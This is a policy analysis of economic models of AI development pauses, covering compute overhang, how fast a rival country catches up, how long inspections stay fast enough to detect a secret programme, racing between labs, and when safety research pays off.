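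Gan's equations also give an intermediate result, with five months lost out of twelve, but they leave out revenue and learning from earlier training runs. Both omissions make catching up look easier than it would be. In the earlier growth models, a gap in methods also fades over a few years.

A jump also requires the limit to end suddenly. A government could let it expire, a court could strike it down, or news of a foreign breakthrough could frighten politicians into repealing it. Recent American policy suggests that such reversals are quite likely. The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and the Trump administration reversed the ban on selling advanced chips to China after three years. AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually, or continuing safety audits of training runs after the ceiling ends.

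Labs could also restart without using all their compute. Gan (2026) calculates in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that a lab starting a year late can follow its original path at the original speed with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. This seems a good answer to the fear of a jump, provided someone can hold labs to one eighth while a competitor uses more.

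### Rivals during a halt

A country that stops alone has to worry about the one behind it. Gan divides the follower's progress into its own research, at a speed *a*, and what it learns from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so the last part of catching up takes longest. A follower that is six months behind and owes about 80% of its progress to the leader needs twelve months to catch up. It would need six if it did all its own research at a constant speed.

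Nobody has measured that 80%. Gan derives it from two guesses by the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. A four-month lead would imply 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%. The importance of distillation to Chinese labs suggests that the share is high, but the lead could be shorter. If the lead is only three months, as Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model, the same 80% would give American labs about six months.

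Governments can lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up with a halted leader. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months, while halving what it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. By these estimates, defences against distillation would preserve the leader's advantage for longer than tighter chip rules, although the model doesn't include the cost of either.

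If both countries stop, neither falls behind, but each has to be able to detect cheating in time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes research needs less and less time to catch up:

| Months since both countries paused | Time for a secret programme to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret programme would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Gan estimates that adequate monitoring would be worth its cost to both countries for 18.9 months. This estimate depends on invented values for survival, control and the price of inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it could not start. The finding that the time to respond steadily shrinks is more robust, because it depends only on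 compute growing. It is another reason to limit chips, since a secret programme would gain nothing from waiting if the stock of compute stayed the same.

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. Over five years, compute that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold.

### How competition sets the speed

Labs in the same country also race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gains from finishing earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the model, the labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months.

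Gan assumed the 18 months, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but it can't show that competition is strong. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of competition fits.

A more general conclusion is that when one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that applied to every lab. OpenAI's decision in September fits this case because it did not restrain competitors. The next day, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development or set penalties. Gan expects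 the companies to race as fast as before because each still gains as much by speeding up.

A rule that covers all the labs in one country isn't enough either. At the 69-month pace, those labs would use only 0.06% of their compute for capability research, and the foreign follower described in the paper on agreements would overtake them after about 14 months.

### When to slow down

It might be best to save any delay for late in AI development, when models are most dangerous. AI Impacts argues that time is worth more then, because researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones and politicians better understand what they face.

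Gan's results are less favourable to late slowdowns if a rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader mostly near the end, which lets the follower catch up when both have very capable models. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, although without a rival it lowers the risk from the leader's own models. Giving capability research a small fixed share of compute throughout, and safety research a quarter of compute, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 41%.

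This ranking may change under different assumptions. The best time for the leader to pause alone is right at the start if the takeoff period is 18 months, but almost 15 months in if it is 36 months. The scenario also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at any stage, which excludes the main reason AI Impacts gives for waiting. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, later research can be more productive, but a late pause can't undo risks a lab has already taken.

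### Whether the extra time would help

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work such as alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. No one knows how much protection that would provide. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of every later model by nearly two thirds, but Gan chose that rate to match another of the AI Futures Project's guesses.

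Whether a lab can stay under a risk ceiling without losing its lead depends heavily on how productive its safety research is. By a rough calculation, the most advanced model in the paper on risk ceilings would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months with all of the lab's compute. The lab has 30 months, which is the normal 18 plus the year it can delay before a rival catches up. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no schedule could meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month limit.

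One schedule that works in Gan's model puts all compute into safety research first and develops the AI models afterwards. It reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan assumes. But customers would get nothing of value for the first two years. A lab that owes tens of billions of dollars a year for compute could not survive that unless a government or very patient investors paid its bills.

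The model also can't show whether a sudden catch-up would be dangerous, because Gan assumes that the risk of moving to a stronger AI model depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. Under this assumption, a jump in capability after a halt does no harm in itself, and the time saved reduces exposure. People who fear an overhang think the speed itself is dangerous, because researchers and governments would miss warning signs if several generations of models arrived within months.

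The highest risk figures depend on what happens after the first country finishes. A joint two-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7% if that country's success ends the danger for everyone, but the risk is 79% if the other country then continues its own, less careful programme.
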